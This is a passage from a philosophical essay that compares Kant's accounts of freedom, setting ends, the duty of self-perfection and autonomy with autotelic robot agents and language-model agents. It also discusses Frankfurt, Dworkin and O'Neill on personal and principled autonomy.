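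On this reading, a system that works mechanically, whether a brain or a circuit, can still be free. Its freedom depends on whether it has a standpoint from which something is open for it to decide. The example agent seems to have no such standpoint, since it computes three probabilities and looks up a number. An agent that writes out arguments for and against a task is harder to judge. Its text has the form of deliberation, but a system that never had anything to decide might produce the same text.

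Kant himself would have wanted more than a standpoint. He wrote in 1788 that if people existed in time as things in themselves, they would be puppets, or automata like those built by the French inventor Vaucanson. A self-conscious being of this kind would be a "thinking automaton", and its sense of its own spontaneity would be a delusion.

### Compatibilism and "functional free will"

Compatibilists hold that free will is consistent with determinism. Nearly 60 per cent of professional philosophers call themselves compatibilists, according to a survey that List cites. In List's version, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, with something like beliefs and desires, if it has alternatives to choose from, and if its intentional states make the difference to what it does. List would credit a system with free will only when explaining it as a choosing agent works clearly better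 than explaining it in some other way. A thermostat fails this test, and so, presumably, does a turnspit. The example agent probably fails it too, because one line of arithmetic explains all its choices of goal.

List allows for alternatives in a deterministic machine by distinguishing levels of description. The exact state of the circuits fixes what happens next. But the same beliefs and aims are compatible with many circuit states, which may lead to different actions, so several actions remain possible at the level of beliefs and aims.

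List requires control as well as alternatives. An agent's intention controls an action only if the same intention would produce the same action in other similar circumstances. By List's standard for alternatives, the pseudo-random generator might seem to give the example agent alternatives, since the agent's learning progress leaves its next goal open. But with the same learning progress and a different seed, the agent would have stacked blocks. Its learning progress therefore did not control the choice of the glued block, and randomness adds alternatives only by taking away control.

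In 2025, the Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela applied List's conditions to existing technology and concluded that agents built on language models have "functional free will". According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. His condition of control, as described in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, requires that an agent's own states or intentions cause its actions and that the actions are not random, so he does not base his case on sampling either.

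Whether Martela is right about Voyager depends mainly on whether beliefs and aims explain its play better than its code does. A fictional drone can show only that some machine could satisfy the conditions for free will. List calls Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own, but he objects to the word "functional" because it suggests a lesser kind of free will. He does not claim that any current system is free.

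Neither account gives machines the kind of freedom Kant was looking for. List says that great apes plausibly have free will as he defines it, and that moral responsibility also requires moral cognition. Kant would have called List's kind of freedom comparative or psychological, and he used the example of the turnspit to criticize theories that offer nothing more. List could fairly answer that Kant's standard is too high for anything in nature to meet.

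### People as part of nature

The turnspit argument applies to anything whose acts follow from an earlier state of the world, and Kant accepts that this includes human beings as objects of science. List quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who says that we are "made of mindless robots and nothing else", meaning our cells. Anyone who uses the turnspit to show that machines can't be free must therefore either accept that people aren't free or explain why the argument doesn't apply to people.

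Kant's explanation is that people are conscious of the moral law. The clerk knows that he ought to have left the money, and so judges that he could have. Years later he may still repent, and Kant considers this quite legitimate even though it undoes nothing. Kant commends the English determinist Joseph Priestley for candidly calling repentance absurd, since Priestley at least accepted what his theory implied.

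This exemption doesn't depend on what people are made of. Kant insists that we know nothing of things as they are in themselves, so he could not have claimed to know that a machine's workings had no free cause behind them. But he would have had no reason to suppose that they did unless the machine gave some sign of recognising that it ought to do something regardless of its goals. The objection to random choice, however, applies to people as well as machines. If the clerk had taken the money because an atom happened to decay in his brain, he would have been unlucky, and no freer than before.

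## Setting an end, 1785 to 1797: how it differs from autonomy and from having a goal

A random draw can't make a choice free, and on Kant's account it can't give anyone an end either. In the *Groundwork*, he says that rational nature differs from the rest of nature in that it sets itself an end. Twelve years later, in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, he says that the power to set oneself an end distinguishes humans from animals. The example agent, a table-top robot, has a sampler that picks a new goal at the start of every episode. Kant must mean more than this by setting an end, because otherwise the robot would have a power he thought no animal had.

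### Why nobody can make me have an end

Kant argues that other people can force my actions but not my ends. Every action has an end, he says, and a thing becomes my end only when I make it the object of my choice. To force an end on me, others would have to perform my own free act for me, which he calls a contradiction: "I can have no end except of my own making."

When a robber points a gun at a cashier and tells him to open the safe, the cashier opens it to stay alive. The threat works only because he already has that end, and it doesn't make him share the robber's end of being rich. Kant uses this point to separate law from ethics. A state can make people pay for a hospital, but it can't make them care whether anyone gets well, so no outside force can secure the duties that concern ends.

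Unlike a threat at gunpoint, advertising can make a boy want a pair of shoes he had never heard of a month ago. Kant would say that the advertiser has given him an inclination, and that the shoes become his end only when he decides to get them. This is plausible for shoes, but if a drug could produce the decision as well as the desire, Kant would have to say that the boy had not really decided anything. His claim that no one can force an end on another person is safe from counterexamples because he defines an end as an object of free choice. Nothing forced into a mind can then count as an end, even if it directs the person's whole life.

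Kant's remarks on happiness are harder to reconcile with the idea that setting an end is a free act, because he says that all people have their own happiness as an end through an impulse of their nature, and that they inevitably will it. He concludes that it can't be a duty, since duty constrains us to ends we adopt reluctantly. The best reply is probably that nature supplies only the general wish for happiness, while each person decides what to pursue as happiness. Kant does leave that decision to each person, and he speaks of ends that people make for themselves in accordance with their impulses. If the reply works, an impulse that someone never chose can supply the object of an end, and the end can still be her own.

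### Goals that training installs

If Kant is right, one party cannot give another an end, so reinforcement learning cannot give a network one. A trained network might still have ends. Parents who drill their daughter at the piano every afternoon can't make music her end, but at sixteen it may be her end because she has taken it up. Kant's claim implies that if a trained system has ends, something in the system must have adopted them, since training could not have made them its ends.

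Kant places a similar limit on improving other people morally. He says I can have no duty to make another person perfect, because a person's perfection consists in being able to set his own ends by his own notions of duty, and nobody else can do that for him. A developer could at most build a system capable of setting ends, and the system would then have to set them itself.

No part of the example agent could adopt a goal. The agent cannot decline a goal at any stage between receiving the goal code and returning a movement. An engineer could add such a stage. For instance, a filter that discards any kind of goal whose learning progress is zero would stop the arm from tugging at the glued block, but it would only sort codes, as the sampler already does.

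A language model's refusal of a task is no better evidence that it has adopted an end than its compliance is, since its developers may have trained it to refuse just as they trained it to comply. A model that accepts some tasks and refuses others, with reasons, still looks more like something that adopts ends. Its training doesn't settle whether it does, because upbringing also shapes what a person will refuse.

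On Kant's account, an agent could also have an end that somebody else proposed. He thinks we have a duty to promote other people's happiness, and that we fulfil it by making their permitted ends our own. If a neighbour asks for help with her gate, for example, getting it to close becomes my end too, although she thought of it.

### A goal, an end and an autonomous will

The example agent's sampler has just drawn "stack", and the arm is lifting a block. The agent is in a goal state, which means only that a represented target steers its movements. If a technician overwrites the code halfway through, the arm turns to pushing, but the agent has not given anything up.

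A retired welder who likes sailing decides to build a boat. He could have spent his savings on a long holiday, but instead he buys timber, clears the garage and turns down invitations. He has freely adopted an end. His rule, "buy timber", is still heteronomous in Kant's terms because it binds him only while he wants a boat, but he is doing nothing wrong.

A friend lent the welder part of the money and has since forgotten about it. The welder repays him on the promised day, though this leaves nothing for sails, because he could not will that everyone should keep a loan whenever the lender forgets. He also has an end, which is to return his friend's money, but his will is autonomous because of the ground on which he adopts his maxim. If he had repaid the same sum on the same day merely to keep a useful friend, he would not have willed autonomously.

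### Humanity and personality

In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, Kant lists three original predispositions in human nature. Animality belongs to us as living beings and covers self-preservation, sex, caring for children and the urge for company, none of which needs reason. Humanity belongs to us as living and rational beings. Personality belongs to us as rational and accountable beings, and is the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient incentive by itself.

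Humanity in this list is a form of self-love in which we judge ourselves happy or unhappy by comparison with others, which takes reason. The welder shows this predisposition if he wants a longer boat than the one next door. Kant thinks it begins as a wish for equality and easily turns into jealousy and rivalry, though nature meant the rivalry to encourage culture. He then distinguishes the predispositions by the role of reason in each. In humanity, reason is practical but serves other incentives. It lays down laws unconditionally only in personality. So a man may plan and compare with great skill, and succeed in everything he attempts, without drawing on personality.

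The meaning of "humanity" shifts a little between the two books, from comparing oneself with others in 1793 to setting ends in 1797. In both, it names a use of reason that need not be guided by the moral law, and Kant gives the capacity for moral motivation a separate name. He goes further in a footnote in the *Religion*, where he says that a being's having reason does not imply that this reason can determine its will unconditionally. He adds that, so far as we can see, such a being might reflect intelligently on how to satisfy its inclinations without ever suspecting that there is a moral law.

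In the footnote, Kant denies only that we can infer the moral capacity from the possession of reason, and his "fact of reason" never depended on that inference. Some commentators regard the footnote as a mistake because it seems to give up his central claim that pure reason can move us to act, but that judgment seems too harsh.

Elsewhere in the book that contains this footnote, Kant says it is contradictory to think of oneself as acting freely and yet as exempt from the moral law. If setting an end is an act of freedom, a being without personality, like the one in the footnote, could not set one, however well it reasoned. One way to avoid this conclusion is to distinguish a weaker kind of end-setting, in which reason only ranks existing desires and plans how to satisfy them. A clever machine might manage that. On the stricter view of 1797, humanity and personality are different capacities,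 but nothing could fully have humanity without personality, so the machine would have goals and plans but no ends. Kant's text clearly supports a distinction between the two capacities, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that they could exist apart.

### What gives rational beings their worth

In the *Groundwork*, Kant commands us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Calling a person an end is odd, since ends are usually things to bring about. Theunissen explains in *The Value of Humanity* that Kant means a limit on action and something for whose sake we act. We may use a taxi driver to get home, but we may not treat him as if that were all he was for. The command doesn't specify which feature of people entitles them to this treatment. If it is the power to set ends, then we owe the same treatment to anything with that power,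 whether or not it is capable of morality.

Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, restates the best-known argument for that answer, which she had first published in 1986. It works back from the things we value to the one who values them:

1. A rational being can't decide to pursue an end without taking it to be good.
2. Most of our ends are simply objects of inclination, which have no value just as such.
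3. So we must be attributing to ourselves a power to confer value on our ends by rationally choosing them.
4. This power is the condition of all other value and has no further condition, so we must value it, and it is what Kant calls humanity.

The welder's boat is not valuable in itself, but he treats it as worth a year of work because it matters to him. Korsgaard argues that he thereby treats himself as someone whose concerns count. Her argument does not apply to the example agent, because a probability of 0.83 for stacking does not amount to taking stacking to be good.

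Critics have concentrated on the fourth step. Ridge's *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?* quotes a passage in which Korsgaard says that rational nature must itself have unconditional value to play its role. But a condition need not share the features of what depends on it. Oxygen, for example, is a condition of every bonfire but is not itself on fire. Korsgaard now gives up the general principle that a condition must share these features. She says that to value a person just is to confer value on what that person chooses or cares about, so anyone who treats his own interests as worth pursuing simply because they are his already values himself. This is a better argument, but it does not answer another objection she reports, that a man might value his own humanity and nobody else's.

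Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, doubts that the argument is Kant's. He finds no regress at the relevant point in the *Groundwork*, only a survey of candidates for an objective end, and he denies that Kant thought people special because they confer value on what they choose. He also accuses Korsgaard of blurring moral and non-moral goodness. A burglar, for example, may carefully choose which silver to steal, but his choice does not make it good that he should have it. Korsgaard could answer that a choice that wrongs somebody is not fully rational, but then the power that confers value would be more than the bare power to set ends.

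The alternative is to place the worth of rational beings in morality. Kant says that the good will is the only thing good without qualification, and that humanity has absolute worth. According to Bader in *The dignity of humanity*, Richard Dean reconciles these claims by identifying humanity with the good will. Kant supports this reading when he writes in the *Groundwork* that only morality makes it possible for a rational being to be an end in itself. But Bader objects that all rational beings have humanity, while not all of them have a good will. Dean's reading therefore seems to leave scoundrels unprotected. Korsgaard, discussing the same sentence from the *Groundwork*, offers a way to soften this consequence. She argues that we can never be certain of anyone's fundamental moral disposition, so we may never treat a person as a mere means on the ground that he is bad. This would protect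 scoundrels in practice, but only because we cannot be certain that they are bad.

Bader thinks both answers mistakenly treat humanity as something valuable. For Kant, good things are states of affairs that an agent should bring about, such as being happy or having a good will. A person already exists before anyone acts, so humanity is not a good in this sense. In morality, the law also comes before the good. A thing is good because we ought to bring it about, so no value can be the ground of the categorical imperative. Even if one accepts a regress, Bader argues, it does not lead to humanity. Tracing useful things back to the source of their value leads to happiness, and tracing conditional goods back to their condition leads to the good will.

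Bader also argues that a single value could not explain all our duties, because the duty not to deceive people calls for respect, the duty to help them calls for promoting something, and the same thing can't demand both. This is less convincing than the rest of his case. Someone who values a friend will refuse to lie to her and will also want her to do well, and both can reasonably be explained by the friend's value. Bader proposes instead that dignity is a status. On his view, to have humanity is to belong to the group over which maxims must be universalisable, so a maxim passes the test only if it could hold for every member.

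Bader's objections tell against using end-setting as the foundation of Kant's ethics. They leave his description of end-setting untouched.

### Heteronomous agents or tools

If we can't claim that AI systems are autonomous, "heteronomous" may seem the natural label. Franz begins with this view in *Kant and the Designation of AI as Autonomous or Heteronomous*. He says that AI machines operate only by hypothetical imperatives, rules of the form "if I am to reach X, I must do Y", and that on Kant's account a being that determines its ends in this way is heteronomous.

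Franz then doubts whether AI machines are even heteronomous. Kant's readers have long argued about whether someone who follows a hypothetical imperative does so by free choice, and machines do not seem to choose freely between hypothetical and categorical imperatives. Franz suggests that they may be heteronomous only in a derivative sense, as tools of beings that set ends. He takes this notion of a tool from Aristotle, by way of the twentieth-century philosopher Hans Jonas. It fits Kant's distinction between persons, whom we can hold to account for what they do, and things, which are only objects of somebody's free choice. Kumar starts from this distinction in *Kantian Agency and the AI Question*.

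Franz's doubt seems right for the example agent. A hypothetical imperative states what someone ought to do, and people often fail to do it. The welder, for example, wants a boat but leaves the timber out in the rain. The arm can fail to stack the blocks, but it can't neglect a requirement that it recognises.

An agent that samples its own goals is a tool only in a somewhat stretched sense. A hammer serves the carpenter's end of driving a particular nail, but nobody in the laboratory has the end of building towers. The designer wants an arm with many skills, and the sampler selects tower-building for one morning. This is still ordinary for a tool, since a farmer who digs an irrigation channel wants a wet field and does not choose where each trickle runs. The case is stranger if the project loses its funding and the arm keeps practising after everyone has left. It would then produce new goals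 every few minutes that serve nobody's end, though this may be no stranger than a forgotten snare that still catches rabbits.

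## Kant's duty to perfect oneself, and agents rewarded for gaining competence

Kant thought that people have a duty to develop their abilities, even before anybody has a use for them. A robot arm that kept practising in an empty laboratory would do much the same. Kant's ethics probably comes closest here to the design of autotelic agents, because engineers often build them to seek competence in general.

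### The man who neglects his talents

In the *Groundwork*, Kant imagines a man with a talent that could make him useful in many ways. The man is comfortably off and would rather enjoy himself than take the trouble to develop it. Kant admits that a world in which everybody lived like this could exist, but he argues that the man could not will such a world. A rational being, Kant says, necessarily wills that all his powers be developed, because they serve him, and were given to him, for all sorts of possible purposes.

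The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant on What We Owe to Ourselves* observes that many of Kant's arguments about duties to oneself appeal to natural law instead of testing maxims or respecting free choices. The idea that talents come with a purpose is open to the same objection. Without that idea, the only reason left to develop talents is their usefulness, and the comfortable man can reply that he already has what he wants.

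Kant gave a fuller argument in 1797. He says we have a duty to be worthy of our humanity, and that the power to set ends characterizes humanity. So we must also acquire the power to carry out the ends we might set. Since nobody knows in advance what these will be, the maxim is to cultivate mind and body for any ends we may encounter, "uncertain which of them may become thy own".

Scholars call this natural perfection. In the main part of the work (translated by J. W. Semple in *The Metaphysic of Ethics*), Kant divides it into powers of mind, such as those we use in mathematics and logic; powers of soul, such as memory and imagination; and powers of the body. He insists that the duty doesn't depend on any advantage it brings. Even if Rousseau was right that we would be better off living as savages, we would still owe it to ourselves not to let our abilities rust.

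The duty is wide, meaning that it commands a maxim but leaves the choice of actions open. Each person decides, by her taste and her estimate of her own ability, whether to learn a craft, go into trade or join a learned profession, and no principle fixes how far she must go. *About the Groundwork* quotes W. D. Ross, who asked what sort of duty this could be if we are free to do it or not as we feel inclined. Kant's answer is that one maxim of duty may limit another, so a nurse may give up her evening classes to look after her father, but the latitude doesn't allow exceptions for laziness.

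The other half of the duty is moral perfection, which means doing one's duty because it is one's duty. Here too, Kant thinks the law can command only that we strive for perfection. He holds that we cannot know our own motives well enough to be certain that even a single action was done from a pure one, and that nobody becomes morally perfect in this life.

### Owing it to oneself

In *Self-Improvement*, the American philosopher Robert Johnson (2011) tries to give the natural half of the duty a stronger justification. He rejects the argument from universal law. In a world where nobody made self-development an end, people would still pick up abilities while pursuing other things. A baker would learn to bake because she wanted to sell bread. A rational person could will that world, since it might contain all the skill anyone needed. But it would lack people who take their own development as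 an end, and Johnson thinks that those who let themselves go fail by "not taking themselves seriously enough".

In his review of the book, Baiasu objects that Johnson uses the same reasoning against Kant's duty to help others, where it doesn't work. People can't know what will make them happy, so they can't know whether their neighbours' selfish plans will happen to provide the help they need. They must therefore will that others help them on principle. The point seems to apply to talents too. If I don't know what ends I will have, I can't count on having happened to pick up the abilities they require. This also answers the comfortable man, who can't be sure he will stay content. But it makes the argument sound like advice to prepare for an uncertain future, and Kant said that the duty doesn't rest on advantage.

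Johnson doesn't want to base the duty on the value of humanity either, so he agrees with Bader about value and obligation. According to the publisher's description at The Portobello Bookshop, he argues that agents who respect themselves and others would, in the right circumstances, accept a principle of self-improvement as something each person owes to herself.

A duty to oneself seems not to bind, because the person who has the duty can also cancel it. If a friend owes me ten pounds, I can let her off, so if I owe it to myself to learn something, it seems that I can let myself off whenever I like. Kant replied that the one who binds and the one who is bound are the same human being considered in two ways, as a free lawgiver and as a creature of nature.

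Johnson's answer, as Baiasu reports it, needs less metaphysics. He compares the duty to perfect oneself to the duty to help people in need. No single person has a right to a particular act of help, so no single person can release me from helping altogether. Similarly, I do not owe myself any particular piano lesson, so there is no particular thing for me to waive. I could waive the whole duty only by giving up my own development as an end, and morality requires me to have that end. This step comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a critic who thinks I can release myself will deny that morality requires the end. Johnson's better suggestion is that it may take more competence to release somebody from an obligation than to have one, much as a child has duties years before she can sign a contract.

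### Effectance and competence rewards

Engineers took their interest in competence from psychology. In 1959 the American psychologist Robert White argued that drives such as hunger, thirst and fear couldn't explain why monkeys take apart a mechanical puzzle with no food inside, or why small children drop the same toy again and again. He proposed that people and animals also have a motive to act on their surroundings and learn to deal with them, which he called effectance. Having an effect satisfies this motive, whether or not the effect is useful for anything else.

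Psychologists have since broadened the idea. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) points out that White thought effectance required something new to happen, while more recent texts in self-determination theory, a school that counts competence among the basic human needs, have dropped that condition. These texts use "competence" for four different experiences: seeing that one's action changes something, using a skill, doing well at a task, and noticing that one's skills are growing. A pianist who plays an old favourite for her guests may have the first three without the fourth, which is closest to what Kant asks for.

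Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan published the standard engineering typology of intrinsic motivation in 2007. Colas and colleagues use its two main families. Knowledge-based motivation depends on how events compare with what the program has already encountered or predicts, so it includes rewards for novelty and surprise. Competence-based motivation concerns how well the program controls events, and rewards it for reaching goals it has generated. Learning progress can belong to either family, depending on whether the program is getting better at predicting events or at causing them.

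Lintunen and colleagues describe a reward that includes novelty in White's sense. In simplified form, it is

reward = size of the change the agent causes / √(number of times it has reached that state)

Suppose a finished tower counts as a change of size 1. The block-moving arm would then receive 1 for its first tower, 0.1 for its hundredth and 0.01 for its ten-thousandth. Its success rate at stacking might meanwhile have climbed from 0.30 to 0.50, so a reward for growing competence would encourage stacking when the novelty reward for it had almost disappeared. If the arm instead swept all the blocks aside, it would produce a new jumble nearly every time, so the novelty reward would stay high even though the arm learned nothing from sweeping.

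### MAGELLAN's estimates of its own competence

The example agent can track its success rate on each of its three kinds of goal, but Gaven and colleagues gave their language-model agent thousands of goals, too many to test one by one. Most earlier methods either paused training to test the agent or relied on an expert to sort the goals into groups.

Their method, MAGELLAN, instead learns to predict the agent's chance of success from the wording of a goal. It feeds the goal to a copy of the agent's language model, and a small added network turns the result into a probability. The program trains this predictor on the outcomes of recent attempts and keeps older versions. If an old version gives a goal a 0.20 chance of success and the current version gives it 0.55, the learning progress is 0.35. The estimate can change even for a goal the agent has never tried, because success at similar goals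 also affects it.

Little-Zoo, the test world, is text-only. Common sense links some of its goals to others, and each goal has a fixed test of success. MAGELLAN did about as well there as a method that used expert groupings of goals. It also predicted the agent's competence at unfamiliar goals, which helped the agent adapt when the researchers introduced new ones. When they froze the language model so that only the added network could learn, the results were poor.

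### The case for a likeness

Gaven and colleagues ultimately want training to raise the agent's average chance of success over the whole goal space, with every goal counting equally. The agent should be able to achieve whichever of these goals somebody later wants. Kant's maxim of natural perfection is nearly the same, since it requires people to make themselves fit for all sorts of ends before they know which ones they will adopt.

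An agent that follows learning progress practises building towers whether or not they are useful, just as Kant's duty to develop a talent doesn't depend on what the talent will earn. Kant leaves open which abilities a person develops, and the agent's abilities likewise depend on practice and luck. Because the goal sampler treats a fall in the success rate like a rise, the example agent also returns to a skill that it is losing, which resembles Kant's duty not to let one's talents rust.

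A defender of the likeness can also use Kant's own argument against him. The *Groundwork* bases the duty on the usefulness of talents for unknown purposes, and a designer who rewards general competence reasons the same way. The defender may say that if this reasoning supports the duty, an agent built on it does what the duty requires.

The similarity in content is real, but unknown purposes matter to Kant because whoever is practising may come to adopt them. A being that sets ends has a reason to want the means to them. The example agent's skills are useful for the designer's experiments, or to a factory that buys the arm, but if the agent sets no ends, they are of no use to the agent itself.

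### After stacking is mastered

Suppose the success rate for stacking has levelled off at 0.95, while the rate for pushing has risen from 0.91 to 0.93. The agent now draws pushing about 87% of the time and stacking about 7%. This is compatible with Kant's duty, which doesn't require anyone to go on perfecting a skill she has mastered, so a carpenter who can cut a perfect dovetail may take up the violin.

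If stacking had stuck at 0.60 because of a poor gripper, the agent would have moved on in the same way. The duty also lets a person stop at a mediocre level, but she can decide whether to stop based on reasons the sampler can't distinguish. She might give up the violin because her children need her evenings, or keep at it for another year because she loves the quartets.

Eventually the agent stops improving at pushing as well. The formula then divides zero by zero, so the designer has to add a rule for that case, such as drawing all three kinds of goal equally often. A person's duty to perfect herself still has a ground when she has stopped improving at everything she does. She may still owe it to herself to maintain her abilities or to try something new.

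The difference in ground separates duty from curiosity in people as much as it separates people from machines. The comfortable man in the *Groundwork* feels no urge to improve, so a theory of effectance would give him no reason to try, but Kant addresses the duty to him in particular. A woman who learns Greek for the pleasure of getting better at it does what the duty requires, but she does it from inclination, and White's effectance motive may explain her conduct completely.

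The two also differ in what counts as failure. The example agent fails an episode when the tower falls, and a sampler that wastes practice is badly designed. Kant judges failure by the person's maxim. A man who practises the cello faithfully for ten years and still plays badly has not failed in his duty, whereas Johnson would fault someone who acquired many skills by accident and never cared about developing himself. Kant is fairly lenient even with people who neglect the duty. He assigns virtue a positive value and vice a negative one, and counts neglect as zero unless the person has made it a principle.

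### Skill without moral perfection

Competence rewards don't distinguish between skills worth having and skills nobody should have. A robot would be rewarded for getting better at picking locks just as it would for getting better at setting bones. Natural perfection, the development of one's abilities, is hardly more selective on its own. Kant says in the *Groundwork* that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him are equally good as instructions, since each serves its purpose perfectly. He adds that parents have their children learn many skills for ends they may never adopt, and are so anxious about this that they commonly neglect to teach them to judge which ends are worth choosing.

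Kant therefore needs moral perfection as well. An engineer might try to supply it by adding a fourth kind of goal, acting rightly, and letting the agent practise that goal whenever its success rate was changing. She would then need a test of success, such as whether the arm had returned a borrowed block. But this would show only what Kant calls legality, the outward agreement of an action with duty. Moral perfection depends on why someone acted, and Kant doubts that people can establish this even about themselves.

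Practice might not produce virtue. Kant denies that virtue is simply a habit formed by repeating good actions for a long time. He says that a habit that doesn't come from firm principles is like any other mechanism, and new temptations can undo it.

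## Personal, principled and engineered autonomy since 1971

For Kant, both virtue and autonomy depend on the principle a person acts on. Most English-speaking philosophers who have written about autonomy since the 1970s instead mean personal autonomy, which is running one's life by desires that one accepts as one's own, whatever their moral content. By the 1990s, some engineers were calling a machine autonomous if it produced its own goals.

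### Wanting to be moved by a desire

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt supplied the model for personal autonomy in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", although his subject was free will. He began from the fact that people have desires about their desires. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have such a desire. A person's will is the desire that produces her action. She has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will.

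Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them better, but does not want to take the drug.

Frankfurt's main cases are two addicts who crave a drug but want to stay off it. The unwilling addict wants to act on the second desire, so when he takes the drug, he is moved by a force he has sided against. The other addict has no preference about which desire he acts on. Frankfurt called him a wanton, someone who "does not care about his will" (quoted in *Frankfurt's Theory*). A wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants. Frankfurt also counted small children and all animals with desires as wantons.

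The example agent's goal sampler selects which goal will steer the arm, but that does not show that the agent has second-order volitions. The unwilling addict can want one desire to win and still act on the other, whereas the sampler's selection always takes effect because whatever it draws becomes the goal. An engineer could add a monitor that marks some goals as unwelcome but has no power to stop them. The program would then be structured like an unwilling addict, but it would remain an open question whether marking a goal amounts to wanting anything.

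Gerald Dworkin turned this hierarchy of desires into a theory of autonomy. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. He had earlier held that autonomy required people to identify with their desires, but he came to doubt that someone could become autonomous just by accepting desires they could not change. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* gives a similar definition that also mentions acting on the desires one endorses.

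Dworkin found writers equating autonomy with about a dozen things, including dignity, independence, self-knowledge and "freedom from obligation", the last of which is close to the opposite of what Kant meant. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill recalls in *Autonomy* (2015 reprint) that Dworkin's book first showed her how bewildering this variety had become.

### The regress and the hypnotist

Suppose a smoker wants a cigarette and also wants to be rid of that desire. On the hierarchical view, the second desire represents what she really wants. But it is only another desire, and she may have acquired it during a strict childhood and never examined it. If it needs the support of a third-order desire, that desire needs support too, and so on without end.

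Frankfurt first replied that a person can commit herself decisively to one of her desires, which settles the matter at every higher level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later appealed to her "satisfaction" with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance when they move her. This stops the regress because satisfaction is the absence of those feelings, not a further attitude. But a person may feel no resistance because she is depressed or worn out, and then she doesn't seem to be governing herself.

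*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) divides the replies to the regress into two schools. Structural theories, such as those of Frankfurt and Michael Bratman, base autonomy on how a person's attitudes fit together now. Procedural theories, among which it counts those of Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele, base it on how she arrived at them.

The difference matters most when somebody has manipulated a person. A hypnotist might give a man a passion for gambling, along with a wish to be moved by it and complete contentment with the arrangement. His desires would then have exactly the structure that Frankfurt's theory requires. Frankfurt accepted this and held that it makes no difference how a person came by the desires he identifies with. Dworkin required "procedural independence", which a person lacks if hypnosis, deception or the like has subverted her reflection. This rightly implies that the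 gambler is not autonomous, but it requires some way to distinguish influences that subvert reflection from those that improve it. A good school and a cult both shape the standards by which their members later judge their own desires. Preferring the school requires some account of good reasoning, which a theory based only on the person's own attitudes cannot provide.

The same question arises about a language model that says it is glad to be helpful. If one course of training produced both the helpfulness and the gladness, a structural theorist need not object, as long as the model really has the attitudes it reports. A procedural theorist would have to decide whether the training was more like education or more like hypnosis.

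Neither school requires the endorsed desires to be decent. A swindler who has thought hard about his greed, approves of it and came by it without manipulation is personally autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) opens by explaining autonomy as being "a law to oneself", which is very nearly Kant's phrase. According to the 2013 revision, someone who cannot tell right from wrong may still govern herself. Kant would not have recognised this as autonomy, because by "law" he meant the moral law. Nor would he have thought that the swindler's endorsement changed his position. It only adds a condition to "Cheat him, if you want his money", making it "Cheat him, if you want his money and are content to want it", which still depends on what the swindler wants.

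### O'Neill's principled autonomy

O'Neill thinks that writers who trace personal autonomy back to Kant are mistaken. In *Reason and autonomy in Grundlegung III* (1989), a chapter of her book *Constructions of Reason*, she attributes the idea of autonomy as acting on reflectively endorsed desires to John Stuart Mill and notes that it has become standard in English since Frankfurt. She then bluntly states the obvious objection to Kant. If obeying my desires is heteronomy, why isn't obeying reason heteronomy too? Kant even calls reason's supreme principle an imperative, which makes it sound like an order from someone else.

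O'Neill's answer begins with people who are trying to reason together but have no agreed authority. Suppose the residents of a building are arguing about whether to excuse a sick neighbour from his share of the repairs. One says that her bishop is in favour, which can be a reason only for those who accept the bishop's authority. Another says that he would simply like it, which can be a reason only for those who care what he likes, and only while he still likes it. O'Neill counts personal preferences, along with states, churches and experts, as authorities of this kind. She calls desires alien because they are contingent, so principles based on them have no authority over people whose desires differ.

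People who want their reasoning to have authority for everyone must therefore give up such principles and act only on maxims that others, whatever their circumstances and characters, could also act on. This is the categorical imperative, which O'Neill takes to be the supreme principle of all reasoning, not only of moral reasoning. She stresses that the test is whether everyone *could* adopt a principle, not whether everyone does. People also need not behave alike, since a principle about washing one's hands before surgery requires nothing of those who never operate.

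On O'Neill's reading, Kant starts with the discipline of relying only on principles open to all, and what we call reason is whatever survives that discipline. He doesn't first show that people are rational and then conclude that they are autonomous. A resident who says "I want it, and I don't care whether that convinces you" refuses the discipline without contradicting himself. O'Neill concedes that the vindication is conditional and that finite beings sometimes reject autonomy. Her argument shows that such a man gives up any claim on the others' agreement, but it gives him no reason to care about losing it.

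In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002), O'Neill named this idea "principled autonomy" and contrasted it with the individual autonomy that medical ethicists ask doctors to respect. She argues that not everybody could act on a principle of taking what one needs from others by force, because the victims could not. Philosophy Now's *Onora O'Neill* summarises the contrast by saying that I won't take your kidneys and you don't take mine, but this makes principled autonomy sound like a bargain, which would bind only people who worry about their own kidneys. For O'Neill, informed consent matters because it helps protect patients from force and deception, however hasty or thoughtless their choices are. *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* grants that she has exposed a real mistake, the belief that autonomous choices deserve respect simply because they are autonomous, but finds her more modest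 purpose for consent inadequate.

Her boldest statement is in *Autonomy* (2003), where she writes that Kant attributed autonomy to principles of action, not to individual selves or processes of choosing. A principle can be autonomous only if it has the form of a law and could hold universally. If it has that form but could not hold universally, it is heteronomous.

This goes too far as a report of Kant's usage. He defines autonomy as a property of the will, and O'Neill herself wrote in 1989 of "autonomous, self-disciplining beings". Kant's text does support the more modest claim that a will is autonomous because of the principles it acts on, not because it is independent of other people.

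A rule can also easily have universal scope. "Practise whatever you are improving at fastest" is general in form, and every agent could follow it without getting in another's way. The example agent's sampling formula is much the same rule, apart from its random draws. This does not make the robot autonomous in Kant's sense, because such a rule is a principle of action only for someone who adopts it.

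### Cups, robots and bank robbers

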